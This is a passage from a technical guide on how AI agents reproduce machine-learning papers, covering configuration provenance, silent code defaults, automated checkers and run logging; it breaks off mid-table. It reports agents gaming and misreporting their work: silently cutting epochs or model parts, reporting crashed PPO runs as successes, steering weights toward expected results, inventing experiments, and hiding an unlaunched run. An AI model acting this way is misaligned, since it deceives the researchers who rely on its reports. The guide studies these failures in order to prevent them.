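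5. A further agent writes a program that runs the combinations. If one is impossible, the program must record an error and may not substitute something similar.
6. Another agent checks the program, and serious errors must be fixed before anyone uses the results.

The configuration in step 1 contains the research question, the published estimates with their exact table locations, the study design and the authors' choices. If the agent can't find a published estimate, it can record what the authors' code produces, but it must mark the number as package output. Gao and Xiao call the configuration the most consequential human input, because the rest of the analysis measures the published conclusion against it. A reproduction agent could follow the same procedure, with a person checking the assumed values before expensive training begins. However, Gao and Xiao don't report how many errors people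 caught at this stage, so the benefit of the review is unclear.

The agents reproduced the main estimates of all ten studies, then ran 1,755 combinations in total. Across the studies' main results, between 22% and 100% of combinations kept the published direction of the effect. One choice often accounted for most of the variation. In one study, the result was statistically significant in 58% of the combinations that used the original definition of the outcome, but in only 2% of those that used another definition.

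The spread covers only the options that the agents propose. When Gao and Xiao repeated the process with an OpenAI model, the overall verdict was the same for six of the ten studies. For one of the others, the new options did not include a control for existing trends that the first analysis had used throughout, and 46% of combinations supported the published conclusion, compared with 10% in the first analysis. Gao and Xiao recommend pooling suggestions from several models.

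The agents cost $28 to $96 per study and worked for two to five hours. Machine learning experiments would usually cost far more, because each combination needs its own training run and many runs need GPUs. Trying three options for each of the invented paper's five missing settings would take 243 runs. It is more practical to vary only the few settings that seem most likely to matter, as in the 12-combination search above, and report the test result for every combination.

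If those results ranged from 83.5% to 84.6%, the paper's 84.2% would be consistent with its description, but the agent still wouldn't know which settings the paper used. If they ranged from 81.0% to 82.1%, none of the choices tried would explain the difference, and the agent should look for another cause, such as a misread value, a bug or a setting missing from its list.

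## Checking the finished configuration and code against the paper

Even if every setting has a value and a label, and the configuration matches the paper, the run can still be wrong. The code may ignore an entry, read it as the wrong type, or use a hardcoded value. A check therefore has to cover the values the program actually uses, and then whether the code does what the paper describes.

### Silent defaults in the code

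Seo and colleagues publish fragments of the code that PaperCoder generated. One of them, for an experiment on time series, contains this line (slightly shortened here):

```python
batch_size = config["training"].get("batch_size", 32)
```

The line looks for an entry called `batch_size` in the training part of the configuration and uses 32 if there isn't one. Suppose the configuration for the invented paper has the correct total batch size of 256 but calls it `total_batch_size`. The program then trains on 32 examples at a time, so an epoch takes 3,125 steps instead of 391, and the whole run takes 9,375 instead of 1,173. If the warm-up stays at 70 steps, it covers about 0.75% of the run instead of 6%. The program reports no error, and comparing the file with the paper won't reveal the mistake.

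Two files in that example contain the same fallback, so someone who corrects one could easily miss the other. Another fragment uses five runs if the configuration doesn't give a number. A reader of the results might then think the paper averaged over five runs.

The remedy is to leave out the fallback for any setting that can affect the experiment:

```python
batch_size = config["training"]["batch_size"]
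```

Now a missing or misnamed entry stops the program before training starts. The program should also reject entries it doesn't recognise, which would expose `total_batch_size` directly. Fallbacks are harmless for settings such as the name of the log folder.

### Numbers that load as the wrong type

Seo and colleagues also corrected five generated repositories by hand until they ran. In one configuration file, they changed a learning rate from `1e-5` to `0.00001`, which is the same number. They don't explain the change, but it was likely meant to fix a mismatched data type, given how Python programs read YAML and that they mention such mismatches among their typical fixes.

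A YAML file doesn't usually declare whether a value is a number or text. According to PyYAML's documentation, the library compares each unquoted value with a set of patterns and assigns the type whose pattern matches. If no pattern matches, PyYAML's source code treats the value as text. PyYAML's pattern for decimal numbers follows YAML 1.1. *Floating-Point Language-Independent Type for YAML Version 1.1* (Ben-Kiki, Evans and Ingerson, 2005) requires a decimal point, and a plus or minus sign in any exponent. `1e-5` has no decimal point, so it loads as text.

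Users who discuss the problem in GitHub's *Numbers in scientific notation without dot are parsed as string* give these examples:

| Written as | Loads as | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `5e-6` | Text | No decimal point |
| `5.0e-6` | Number | |
| `5.0e6` | Text | No sign in the exponent |
| `5.0e+6` | Number | |

One user points out that this behaviour is correct under YAML 1.1. Version 1.2 makes the decimal point optional, so libraries that follow different versions can read the same file differently.

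A learning rate that loads as text usually causes an error when the program tries to calculate with it. Other mistakes are harder to notice because the value is still a number. If someone writes a training, validation and test split as `8:1:1`, PyYAML reads it as a whole number in base 60, a notation meant for times and angles, and returns 28,861.

The program should check the type and range of every value after loading the configuration file. For example, the learning rate has to be a positive number, and the number of epochs a positive whole number. Some of PaperCoder's code declares the batch size as an integer, but Python doesn't enforce such declarations when the program runs.

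Writing `0.00001` doesn't always solve the problem. In another GitHub discussion (2021), users found that this form could also turn into text, although 0.0001 did not. Their program loaded the configuration with one library, changed and saved it, then loaded the result with PyYAML. One user suggested that saving the file had changed the number's form, because Python prints 0.00001 as `1e-05`. The invented paper's learning rate of 0.00003 would have the same problem. A program that saves and reloads its configuration should repeat the type checks.

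### Comparing the values in use with the records

A saved resolved configuration makes these errors visible. The program should write it after creating the model, the optimizer and the data loader, and take the values from those objects. Copying them from the configuration file would only repeat what the file contains. A short script can then compare each value with its provenance record. For the invented paper, the result might look like this:

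| Setting | Provenance record | Value in use | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total batch size | 256, stated | 32 | The code used its fallback |
| Weight decay | 0.01, assumed | 0.01 | The two agree |
| AdamW's constant against division by zero | None | 0.00000001 | PyTorch supplied a default that nobody had listed |
| Warm-up steps | 70, derived | None | The code never sets up a warm-up |

The agent can keep the default for AdamW's constant, but it should add the missing record.

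This comparison is best made after debugging, because repairs can change settings too. When Seo and colleagues corrected the file with the learning rate, they also replaced a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 1.5-billion-parameter one, perhaps to fit their hardware. In another repository, they added a sampling temperature of 0.7 and several related settings directly to the code. A check of the original configuration file would have missed both changes.

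Even if every value in the configuration matches the paper, the code may use one of them incorrectly. For example, it could clip the gradient after the optimizer has updated the weights, so the clipping threshold would have no effect. A person or a model has to read the code to find such an error.

### Three measures of how well a configuration follows the paper

Anyone who wants to compare agents, or to find out whether a new prompt reduces fabrication, needs to count the errors. A person first lists the settings that the experiment needs and marks those that the paper states, without looking at the agents' configurations. Three measures then cover the main ways to go wrong:

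- **Unsupported share of stated labels:** the share of the values labelled as stated that the paper doesn't support.
- **Silent filling of unstated settings:** the share of the settings missing from the paper for which the agent presents a value as stated.
- **Recovery of stated values:** the share of the settings in the paper for which the agent gives the correct value and labels it as stated.

Suppose an experiment needs 40 settings, and the paper states 22 of them. An agent that audits its configuration labels 24 values as stated and flags the other 16:

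| What the agent did | Settings the paper states | Settings the paper omits |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled a correct value as stated | 20 | 0 |
| Labelled a misread value as stated | 1 | 0 |
| Labelled an invented value as stated | 0 | 3 |
| Flagged the setting | 1 | 15 |
| Total | 22 | 18 |

A second agent presents all 40 values as stated in the paper. We assume, in its favor, that it correctly reads all 22 values the paper does state.

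| Measure | Agent with an audit | Agent that labels everything as stated |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported share of stated labels | 4 of 24 (16.7%) | 18 of 40 (45.0%) |
| Silent filling of unstated settings | 3 of 18 (16.7%) | 18 of 18 (100%) |
| Recovery of stated values | 20 of 22 (90.9%) | 22 of 22 (100%) |

An evaluation that measured only recovery would give the higher score to the agent that invented 18 settings. Measuring only silent filling would be no better, because an agent could get a perfect score by labelling nothing as stated.

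The audited agent scored 16.7% on both measures by coincidence. The misread value counts towards the unsupported share but not towards silent filling, because the paper states that setting. The counts are so small that one more invented value would raise silent filling to 22.2%, so a fair comparison of two agents needs combined counts from many papers. The measures also treat all settings alike, although an invented learning rate usually does more damage than an invented seed.

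### Checking code with a list extracted from the paper

Zhou and colleagues' RePro system automatically lists a paper's requirements and uses the list to correct the code. A language model goes through the paper three times, looking first for the main parts of the experiment, then for specific settings, and finally, paragraph by paragraph, for anything it missed. It splits what it finds into separate facts, about 895 per paper, and removes repeated and irrelevant ones. This leaves an average of 164 criteria that the code can pass or fail.

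Zhou and colleagues compared RePro's lists of criteria with the requirements that experts had written for the 20 papers in PaperBench. The lists covered 79% of the experts' requirements on average, ranging from 51% to 98%. Most of the missing requirements depended on figures or on material outside the main text.

Only 60% of RePro's criteria matched one of the experts' requirements, but the others weren't necessarily wrong. For one paper, the experts put a learning rate of 1e-6 and a batch size of 4 in one requirement, while RePro had a separate criterion for each. The language model that compared the lists could miss such matches. RePro also listed definitions and formulas that the experts had left out. Neither percentage measures how many criteria misstate the paper.

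The system then repairs the code in rounds:

1. A verifier takes one criterion at a time, describes what the code should do and what it does, and gives a pass or a fail.
2. A planner reads all the failures and writes a list of changes, with separate parts for the configuration file and the code.
3. An editor makes the smallest changes that carry out the plan.

The rounds continue until the code meets every criterion, up to a limit of four. RePro's verifier compares the code with specific statements from the paper, whereas PaperCoder's verifier rewards a complete configuration.

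The average score on the version of PaperBench that grades only code was 52.8% before any repairs. It rose to 55.8%, 58.8%, 60.2% and 62.6% over four rounds of repair, then fell to 61.4% in a fifth. Scores for individual papers were much less steady. One went from 41.8% after the third round to 62.3% after the fourth and 47.5% after the fifth. Zhou and colleagues used the average on these same papers to decide to stop after four rounds, so 62.6% is probably a little higher than the system would score on new papers.

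The quality of the list made a large difference. Without the paragraph-by-paragraph reading, repairs added about 3 points instead of 10, for a final score of 55.9%. The final score was 58.2% when each criterion could contain several facts. Per paper, the full list cost $3.95, the repairs cost $1.85, and the first version of the code cost $0.63.

This method can miss invented settings because its criteria cover only what the paper states. If the paper gives no weight decay, code with an invented value of 0.01 could pass every check. To catch such settings, someone would have to add criteria from the inventory, such as "the paper gives no weight decay, so the value must be labeled *assumed*".

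Repairs can also create silent defaults. RePro's editor receives the same conflicting instructions about defaults that appear in PaperCoder's coding prompt. In an example in the planner's prompt, the developer corrects a scaling factor by changing its default in the code from 2.0 to 4.0. Such a change can satisfy the criterion but leaves the value outside the configuration file.

Some errors remained after the repairs. For one paper, the generated code loaded all the required datasets, but its validation script always tested the same split. The code failed every related requirement in PaperBench. Zhou and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the language model that graded the code, which they argue rejected correct code for being written differently. That explanation seems fair for some of the other failures they describe, but a script that tests only one split doesn't run the paper's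 full evaluation.

### How well models find discrepancies

RePro's scores don't show how often its verifier detects a mismatch. Baumgärtner and Gurevych measured mismatch detection more directly with SciCoQA, which contains 635 discrepancies between papers and code.

The 92 real mismatches between paper and code come from a search of 10,636 GitHub issues and 171 reproducibility reports. Qwen3 picked out likely cases from the issues and GPT-5 from the reports, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked each remaining case against the paper and the code. GPT-5 created the other 543 mismatches by altering code from 204 repositories so that it no longer matched the paper.

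About half of the real discrepancies concern the algorithm or the loss. The rest concern the model, data, training or evaluation, and include settings such as the training schedule. But the dataset excludes wrong defaults that users can override, so it provides only indirect evidence about ordinary settings.

The most relevant cases are those where the code contains something important that the paper doesn't mention, because an invented setting in a reproduction is also in the code but not the paper. These were also the hardest for models to find. A model can search the code for a step the paper describes, but to find something the paper omits, it has to identify which of the many details in the code the paper should have mentioned.

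Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 models each paper with its code and asked them to list discrepancies between the two. The best two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real discrepancies. GPT-5 found 70.0% of the artificial ones, but it had created them. Models did worse when the paper and code were longer.

The best models still found roughly half as many real discrepancies when they saw only the code and not the paper. This may be because repositories often summarise the paper in a readme file, or because the models remembered some papers from training. Most of the models did worst on papers from 2025, which suggests that newly published papers are a harder test.

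To measure false alarms, the researchers checked the reports of three models on 20 papers. They combined the confirmed discrepancies with those already in the dataset, which gave 129 in total:

| Model | Share of reports that were correct | Share of the 129 found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 69.9% | 55.8% |

The models' false alarms had several causes. Some passages in the papers were ambiguous. GPT-5 sometimes made wrong assumptions about what a library function does. Gemini once reported an error because converting the paper to text had dropped a term from a formula, and once because it had recalled a formula from a different paper. GPT-OSS often misunderstood the code, for example when a variable had a different name in the paper.

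### Searching in both directions

*Dude* finds many more of the real discrepancies by dividing the work among several agents. Some extract statements from the paper and look for them in the code. Others extract notable choices from the code, including hyperparameters and fallback branches, and look for them in the paper.

Searching in both directions produces more false alarms unless the system controls them. Agents on the code side may read too much into a general statement. If a paper mentions only "normalisation", an agent might assume one method and report the code for using another. To prevent this, an agent with the paper rereads the passage and clarifies the statement, then an agent with the code rechecks it, for up to two rounds. Agents may also report routine code that no paper would describe, so a filter removes details that seem unimportant to the paper's contribution.

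The table shows results with GPT-5.4 on the 92 real discrepancies in SciCoQA. The counts follow from the published percentages and leave out valid reports of discrepancies that aren't in the dataset.

| System | Discrepancies found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 54 (58.7%) | 5 |
| One agent told to search in both directions | 59 (64.1%) | 11 |
| Several agents, with neither rereading nor filter | 69 (75.0%) | 24 |
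| Dude without the filter | 75 (81.5%) | 26 |
| Dude without the rereading | 69 (75.0%) | 10 |
| Dude | 74 (80.4%) | 5 |

With the full system, 93.7% of the counted reports were correct. When the system used the newer GPT-5.5, this rose to 96.2%, and it found 82.6% of the discrepancies. A single agent with GPT-5.5 found only 64.1%, so dividing the work still helped with a stronger model.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 46.7% that Baumgärtner and Gurevych report, because a different model judged the matches. All the systems could also search the web, where the GitHub issues and reports behind the dataset are public, so they could have found the known discrepancies there. A test on 20 recent papers makes this explanation less likely. In that test, Dude reported 45 valid discrepancies and 3 invalid ones, while a single agent reported 29 valid and 3 invalid.

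One remaining false alarm occurred because the system treated a demonstration notebook as the official code. The notebook ran a single trial, whereas the paper's experiment averaged several. A reproduction repository can cause the same error if it contains a small test configuration beside the real one, so the checker has to identify which file the reported run used.

The system also missed a case where the code limited a module's outputs to between 0 and 1, because the limit came only from the mathematical function the code applied.

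Dude's filter suits a reviewer who wants only the important discrepancies, but it could hide fabricated settings. An agent might well dismiss an invented weight decay of 0.01 as unimportant to the paper's contribution. For checking a configuration, asking about every entry in the inventory is safer.

### How far to rely on a model as a checker

These results suggest that a discrepancy reported by a good system is usually real and deserves attention. A report with no discrepancies is much weaker evidence that the code matches the paper. Suppose the code for the invented paper contains five fabricated settings, and a checker has an 80% chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, it will find all five only 33% of the time. With a 46.7% chance of finding each setting, it would find all five about 2% of the time. The real chances are unlikely to be independent, especially if the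 same model wrote the code and checks it, because a model may be less likely to flag the kinds of values it tends to generate.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych conclude that models cannot yet verify code on their own. They consider missed discrepancies worse than false alarms, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but has no reason to look for a problem the checker missed. Dude's results are considerably better than those they based this conclusion on, but it still missed almost a fifth of the discrepancies.

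It makes sense to use a model only for checks that an ordinary program can't do. A program can check values, types, quotations and arithmetic exactly, with very little compute. A model can then read the code to see whether it follows the method described in the paper, and a person can review the model's reports and the assumed values that seem most likely to affect the result.

Anyone who relies on a model to check configurations can test it first by changing, say, ten settings in a copy of a configuration they have already checked and counting how many of the changes the model finds. In SciCoQA, the models that found more artificial discrepancies also found more real ones, with a correlation of 0.94, so this test should help in choosing between checkers. But the leading models found a larger share of the artificial discrepancies than of the real ones, so the test will probably make a checker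 look better than it is.

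## Keeping settings fixed during the run and reporting changes

An agent can still change a configuration after training starts, even if it passed every check. When the GPUs run out of memory, a download fails, or the time limit is too close, an agent that has to deliver a result changes whatever is blocking the run, often a setting that the paper states. The agent's report may still list the original values.

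### Repairs that keep the experiment the same

Suppose the invented paper's model runs out of memory with 32 examples on each of the 8 GPUs. Memory use grows with the number of examples a GPU processes at once, so the usual repair is to halve that number to 16. On its own, this also halves the total batch:

- Examples per update: 16 × 8 = 128.
- Updates per epoch: 100,000 ÷ 128 = 781.25, rounded up to 782.
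- Updates in all: 3 × 782 = 2,346 instead of 1,173.

The model now gets twice as many updates, each based on a noisier gradient.

Gradient accumulation avoids this. Each GPU processes 16 examples, keeps the gradient, processes another 16 and combines the two gradients before the optimizer updates the weights. The total batch is 16 × 8 × 2 = 256, and the run still has 1,173 updates. If the loss is an average over examples, the gradient for all 32 examples is the average of the two gradients. The update is then the same as before, apart from rounding and any randomness in the model.

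Some coding mistakes undo this equivalence without causing an error:

- The program adds the two gradients but doesn't halve the sum. AdamW largely cancels the doubling because it scales each update by the typical size of past gradients. But a clipping threshold of 1.0 now acts on gradients whose true size is only 0.5.
- The program advances the learning rate schedule after every half-batch. Warm-up then ends after 35 updates, and a linear decay reaches zero after about 587, so the second half of the training does nothing.
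- The program averages the loss over the tokens in each half-batch. If one half has 1,000 tokens and the other 3,000, each token in the shorter half counts three times as much.

For some models, gradient accumulation changes the experiment even when the code is right. Batch normalisation, which is common in image networks, rescales values using the mean and variance of the examples that a GPU processes together. With accumulation, those statistics come from 16 examples instead of 32, and averaging the gradients afterwards doesn't correct them. Language models usually normalise each token separately, so the invented paper's model should be unaffected. Accumulation also affects contrastive methods, which train a model to tell each example apart from the others in its batch, because a smaller group offers fewer comparisons. For both kinds of affected model, the program can save memory by recomputing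 intermediate results instead of storing them, which takes longer but leaves the batch intact.

Other problems also have repairs that preserve the experiment and repairs that don't:

| Problem | Keeps the experiment | Changes the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Memory runs out | Accumulation, or recomputing intermediate results | Shorter texts, smaller images, a smaller model |
| A download fails | Trying again, or getting an identical file elsewhere and comparing hashes | A different model, random starting weights, synthetic data |
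| Time runs short | Saving the training state and continuing later | Fewer epochs, examples or seeds |

The saved training state has to include the model's weights, the optimizer's running averages, the position in the schedule and the state of the random number generator. Otherwise the program partly restarts the training when it resumes.

### How ABE-Ralph restricts repairs

Yu and colleagues' system, ABE-Ralph, sets limits on repairs before the run starts. A YAML file called a contract lists the parts of the method that the code must contain, the rules for data and training, and the metrics and claims to test. For instance, it can set a minimum number of training examples so that the agent can't quietly use fewer.

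The agent then works in stages with time limits. It reads the contract, looks for the real dataset (it is not allowed to create a synthetic one), finds reference code and plans the program. It tests the program on 5 to 10 examples, does the main run, and then writes a report.

If the program fails, the agent may change how the program runs but not anything the contract fixes. Yu and colleagues give the example of a memory error with 256 × 256-pixel images, which an unrestricted agent might shrink to 64 × 64. ABE-Ralph's rules keep the image size and allow gradient accumulation or a smaller batch on each GPU. Yu and colleagues list these two as alternatives, but a smaller batch without accumulation also changes the experiment, as the arithmetic above shows.

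Three layers of checks follow the run:

1. The quantitative check asks whether the method beats the baseline (the method it competes with) as it did in the paper, and whether the result is close enough to the published one.
2. The semantic check uses a language model to judge whether the experiment and its evidence support the paper's claims.
3. The structural check parses the code and looks for the required parts of the method.

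The pseudocode in the appendix describes weaker checks. The quantitative check only confirms that the results file has entries for the right datasets and method. The semantic check gives the model the paper's claims and the agent's report, but not the logs. The structural check searches one file for the required modules. If an agent trained for fewer epochs and didn't report it, all three checks could miss the change.

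The published sample contract has a similar gap. GPT-4.1 wrote it for a reproduction of Dense Passage Retrieval, a method for finding text that answers a question. The contract gives expected scores with acceptable ranges and limits the work to 18 hours on a laptop GPU. But it gives no learning rate, batch size or number of epochs, and a note allows "smaller batch sizes, and fewer epochs" without setting a minimum. A contract would need to include the whole configuration to keep settings fixed.

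### What went wrong in 30 runs

Yu and colleagues used ABE-Ralph to reproduce 30 well-known methods, with one run each. They report that 93% of the runs executed robustly, but only 13 of the 30 (43%) were free of the faults they looked for:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| No fault found | 13 |
| Incomplete experiment | 16 |
| Silent change to the protocol | 6 |
| Core method or main comparison missing or compromised | 5 |
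| Paper's conclusion reversed at small scale | 4 |
| Results saved under unexpected names | 2 |

The categories overlap, with 33 faults in 17 runs. All but one of the faulty runs were incomplete.

In one run, the agent was supposed to fine-tune PEGASUS, a model that summarises text. It couldn't download the trained weights, so it started from random ones and trained for three epochs on 50,000 examples. The result showed how fast an untrained model learns, which the paper wasn't testing. In another run, the agent was testing PPO, a reinforcement learning method, on simulated robots. All nine robot runs crashed, but the agent still reported success at simulated robot control because PPO had worked on a much simpler pole-balancing task.

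Only one of the six cases, the PEGASUS run, clearly involved a reduced training budget, although Yu and colleagues describe silent changes mainly as cuts to settings such as the batch size or number of epochs. The others included a missing training technique and a misconfigured data setting, which could have been mistakes rather than attempts to get around a limit. The figure of 6 in 30 is therefore a rough count of unreported departures from the paper, and only weak evidence of how often agents secretly reduce the batch size.

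### Why written constraints were not enough

Yu and colleagues also tested four other systems with prompts equivalent to the contracts. Claude Code, a general coding agent, still often removed parts of a neural network or lowered the image resolution to get a program to finish. It took these shortcuts even though the constraints were in its prompt, so it makes more sense to have a separate program enforce them than to rely on the agent to follow them.

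ABE-Ralph did better than the other systems on a composite score out of 100:

| System | Composite score |
|---|---|
| ABE-Ralph | 58.8 |
| Claude Code | 51.0 |
| Claw-AI-Lab | 39.9 |
| ARC | 33.0 |
| GPT-4o without an agent framework | 30.8 |

Yu and colleagues designed this score themselves, combining the layout of the code (20%), reliability (25%), rigour (25%) and completeness (30%). Alignment with the original method is a separate score, on which ABE-Ralph got 90 and Claude Code 78. Yu and colleagues don't report how often each system took shortcuts, so we can't tell from the comparison how many ABE-Ralph prevented. It didn't prevent them all, as its own 17 faulty runs show.

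In an ablation study of the three layers, the full system scored 44.2. Removing the quantitative layer lowered the score by 0.7 points, and removing the structural layer lowered it by 1.6. Removing the semantic layer lowered it by 5.5 and made the results much more variable. This suggests that asking whether the experiment still tests the paper's claim is more useful than checking numbers or looking for modules.

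The evidence for this is fairly weak, though. According to the appendix, the researchers removed a layer by deleting blocks of the agent's instructions, such as those for auditing its work and looking for root causes. The 5.5 points may therefore come partly from the agent working better, not only from detecting faults better. The full system's score of 44.2 is also well below the 58.8 in the main comparison, and Yu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

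### Training an agent to scale down faithfully

When the original experiment can't be made to fit the available hardware or time, the agent has to run a smaller one that still tests the same claim. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Faraday to do this on a set of tasks called Replica.

Replica has 310 tasks from 100 papers. In each, the agent gets a paper with one results figure removed and has to recreate it by running the experiment, using a seventh of an H200 GPU for one hour. If the full experiment won't fit within these limits, the agent is instructed to run the most faithful smaller version and explain what it changed and why. It is also warned of a penalty for scaling down an experiment that would have fitted.

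Claude Opus 4.7 writes a marking guide for each task without seeing the original figure. GPT-5.5 then inspects the agent's code, outputs and history for up to ten minutes and gives five scores between 0 and 1:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well the results support the paper's claim
- whether the code implements the paper's experiment
- how well the agent used its time and computing power
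- whether it acted honestly and followed the rules

One marking guide covers the reproduction of a figure that compares two versions of a neural network as a timing task gets harder. The agent may use fewer seeds and difficulty levels, but it must keep the original task and train both versions, since the comparison needs both.

The final score is the average of five scores, one of them for honesty. An agent that got zero for honesty and full marks on the other four would still average 0.8, although Faraday's instructions warn that fabrication will score zero.

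Faraday is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that plans the research and delegates the programming to GPT-5.5. Falck and colleagues trained it on 242 machine learning tasks, using these scores as rewards, and held out 68 tasks from AI-for-science papers for testing. It outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks. On the test tasks, it scored on average 6% higher than Claude and 8% higher than GPT-5.5.

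Some runs show what the training may have taught. In a task about timing, a network failed to learn, and Faraday's coding agent tried to set the network's weights by hand. Faraday stopped this and found a way to train the network. GPT-5.5, working alone, used the starting weights and extra loss terms to steer the network towards the expected behaviour, then chose a favourable point in training to report.

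But the scores don't show that Faraday is generally more faithful. On the training tasks, it roughly matched Claude on implementation and honesty, and its advantage came from the other scores. On tasks chosen because two versions of the judge disagreed, the judge's rankings agreed only weakly with those of human experts, with a correlation of 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. The experts' correlation with each other was only 0.30. In a separate test, experts ranked Faraday above both rivals in 29 of 41 comparisons, but Falck and colleagues had chosen cases where the judge already gave Faraday a clear lead.

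Falck and colleagues had Claude rewrite GPT-5.5's prompt 24 times using the judge's feedback, but the final prompt was not meaningfully better than the original. It does contain a useful rule, which is to reduce the number of examples, seeds or conditions before cutting anything the figure is meant to test.

Scaling down one setting usually means recalculating others. If the agent uses only 25,000 of the invented paper's 100,000 examples, each epoch has 98 steps and the run has 294, so the 6% warm-up drops from 70 steps to 17. If the agent left it at 70, warm-up would take up almost a quarter of training.

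### Invented details in the write-up

Even if the settings stay fixed during the run, the agent can misreport them afterwards. When it writes a methods section, it may fill gaps with typical details, as it does in a configuration. For example, if its files don't give the GPU type, it may name a common one.

Clark (2024), in *Import AI 383*, listed hallucinated experimental details among the weaknesses of papers by The AI Scientist, an early system for automating research. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a later system that reported additional experiments it had never run, despite explicit instructions not to. These invented experiments tended to appear in ablations and further analysis, where reviewers are less likely to notice them than in the main results.

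The problem persists in newer models. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, examined 800 research runs by eight combinations of model and harness. A language model judge with access to each run's code, logs and report found that the code differed from the described method in 72.1% of runs. In 60.5%, the report contained claims that no run supported. The tasks involved new research, so the rates for reproductions may differ. The judge makes mistakes, although it agreed well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs.

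Unsupported claims were about equally common in all eight combinations, but made-up results were much rarer in the strongest ones. Made-up results appeared in 3 of 100 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and 36 of 100 with Qwen3.7-Max. Stronger models may therefore invent fewer numbers but still describe the experiment they planned instead of the one they ran.

Asking the agent to review its own report is not a reliable remedy. In 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its review and then left the conclusion unchanged. A known gap can also disappear from a report. In one case from *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, an agent noted in its log that one configuration "was not launched". It later added to the same file, "No attempted contract item remains incomplete." That might be literally true, since the agent never attempted the run, but most readers would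 conclude that nothing was missing.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numerical claims in 18 papers that agents wrote for the same benchmark. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. In a reproduction of the invented paper, for example, the agent might report the accuracy from a two-epoch trial beside the settings of the three-epoch run.

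Searching the files for a number is therefore a poor check. In the tests by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, this search accepted 87–95% of the numbers that came from the wrong source. Their own program also checks whether the surrounding text points to the right result. People could trace 78 of the 85 claims it approved (92%), but it approved only about a quarter of all claims. Most of the claims it didn't approve were also traceable, so a missing approval is a reason to check the claim again but doesn't prove an error.

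### Filling in the settings table from the run logs

These errors are easier to prevent than to find later. The training program can record its settings, hardware and library versions as it runs, and a script can turn the log into the report's settings table. The agent writes the text around the table but doesn't type in the values.

Suppose the invented paper's experiment ran out of both memory and time. The table might look like this:

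| Setting | Paper | Log of run 7 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 8, type not stated | 8 NVIDIA A100 |
| Total batch size | 256 | 256 (16 × 8 × 2) |
| Epochs | 3 | 2 |
| Updates | 1,173 (derived) | 782 |
| Warm-up steps | 70 (derived) | 46 |
| Peak memory use | Not stated | Not recorded |

The number of updates should come from a counter in the training loop, because copying it from the configuration would hide that a run stopped early. The script should generate the results table in the same way and give it the same run number, so that a score can't end up beside another run's settings. If the log lacks a value, the script writes "not recorded" and the agent leaves that entry unchanged.

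Some recent papers handle missing records well. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) takes its hardware details from files saved with each run. It gives no figure for total compute because the records of preliminary and failed runs are incomplete. *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* (2026) lists library versions that were recorded only after the experiments, and labels the list a retrospective snapshot.

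Code that an agent copies from elsewhere can contain its own settings, so the log should cover copied code too. The system in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) keeps execution logs and a file that links each piece of copied code to its source.

### Recording a deviation

The table shows that run 7 had two epochs instead of three, but not why. A deviation entry gives the reason:

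```yaml
- setting: training.epochs
  planned: 3
  used: 2
  runs: [7]
  decided: before training, no test result seen
  reason: 12-hour limit; one epoch takes about 5 hours
  also_changed:
    training.total_steps: {planned: 1173, used: 782}
    schedule.warmup_steps: {planned: 70, used: 46}
  possible_effect: accuracy may be lower than in the paper
  evidence: logs/run_7.txt
```

The entry does not change the provenance record. The paper still states three epochs, so changing the record to two would misquote the paper by presenting an honest deviation as its original setting.

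The agent should write the entry when it makes the change. An explanation written after the test result is easier to adjust to fit that result, and readers can use the `decided` field to check whether this could have happened. If the agent stopped training early because the accuracy had reached the value reported in the paper, the entry has to give that as the reason.

Repairs that preserve the experiment need only a short entry. For the memory problem, the entry would include the change in batch size on each GPU from 32 to 16, the increase in gradient accumulation from one step to two, and the unchanged total batch size of 256. Readers can then check whether the model has any layers that are affected by the smaller batch on each GPU.

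A program can look for missing entries by comparing the resolved configuration at the end of the run with the planned one. Every difference needs an entry, and the program can hold back the report until the agent adds any that are missing. The comparison won't catch changes outside the configuration, such as an edit that removes part of the model, so the program should also compare the code's hash with the one from before the run.

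## How wrong settings change reproduction results

Some wrong settings get past even careful checks, and their effect on the result is hard to predict. A wrong setting can make a sound paper look irreproducible, leave the score unchanged, or reverse a comparison between two methods.

### One wrong batch size

If an agent in the running example uses a total batch size of 32 instead of 256, training runs for 9,375 steps instead of 1,173, as in the earlier case of the misnamed entry. A warm-up fixed at 70 steps then falls from 6% of training to 0.75%.

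The agent entered one wrong number, which also changes other quantities. The figures below assume a learning rate that falls linearly to zero and a weight decay of 0.01.

| Quantity | Correct run | Run with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Examples behind each update | 256 | 32 |
| Random error in each gradient, relative to the correct run | 1 | About 2.8 |
| Sum of the learning rates over all steps | 0.018 | 0.14 |
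| Share of each weight removed by weight decay | 0.018% | 0.14% |
| Examples used during warm-up | 17,920 | 2,240 |

The noisier updates could make training unstable, but there are eight times as many of them, so the model can move further from its starting point. This improves results if the original run ended too early, but worsens them if the model begins to memorise its training examples. The effect of the warm-up change is also unclear, because the warm-up covers an eighth as many examples but the same 70 updates. We can't tell from the arithmetic which effect is largest.

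In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a very similar change. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a small language model from Google, on 100,000 maths problems. They used LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains two small matrices added to each chosen layer. They kept the number of epochs the same, so a smaller batch meant more updates, as in the running example. The table gives the average accuracy on two maths tests over three runs.

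| Learning rate | Batch of 128 | Batch of 16 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
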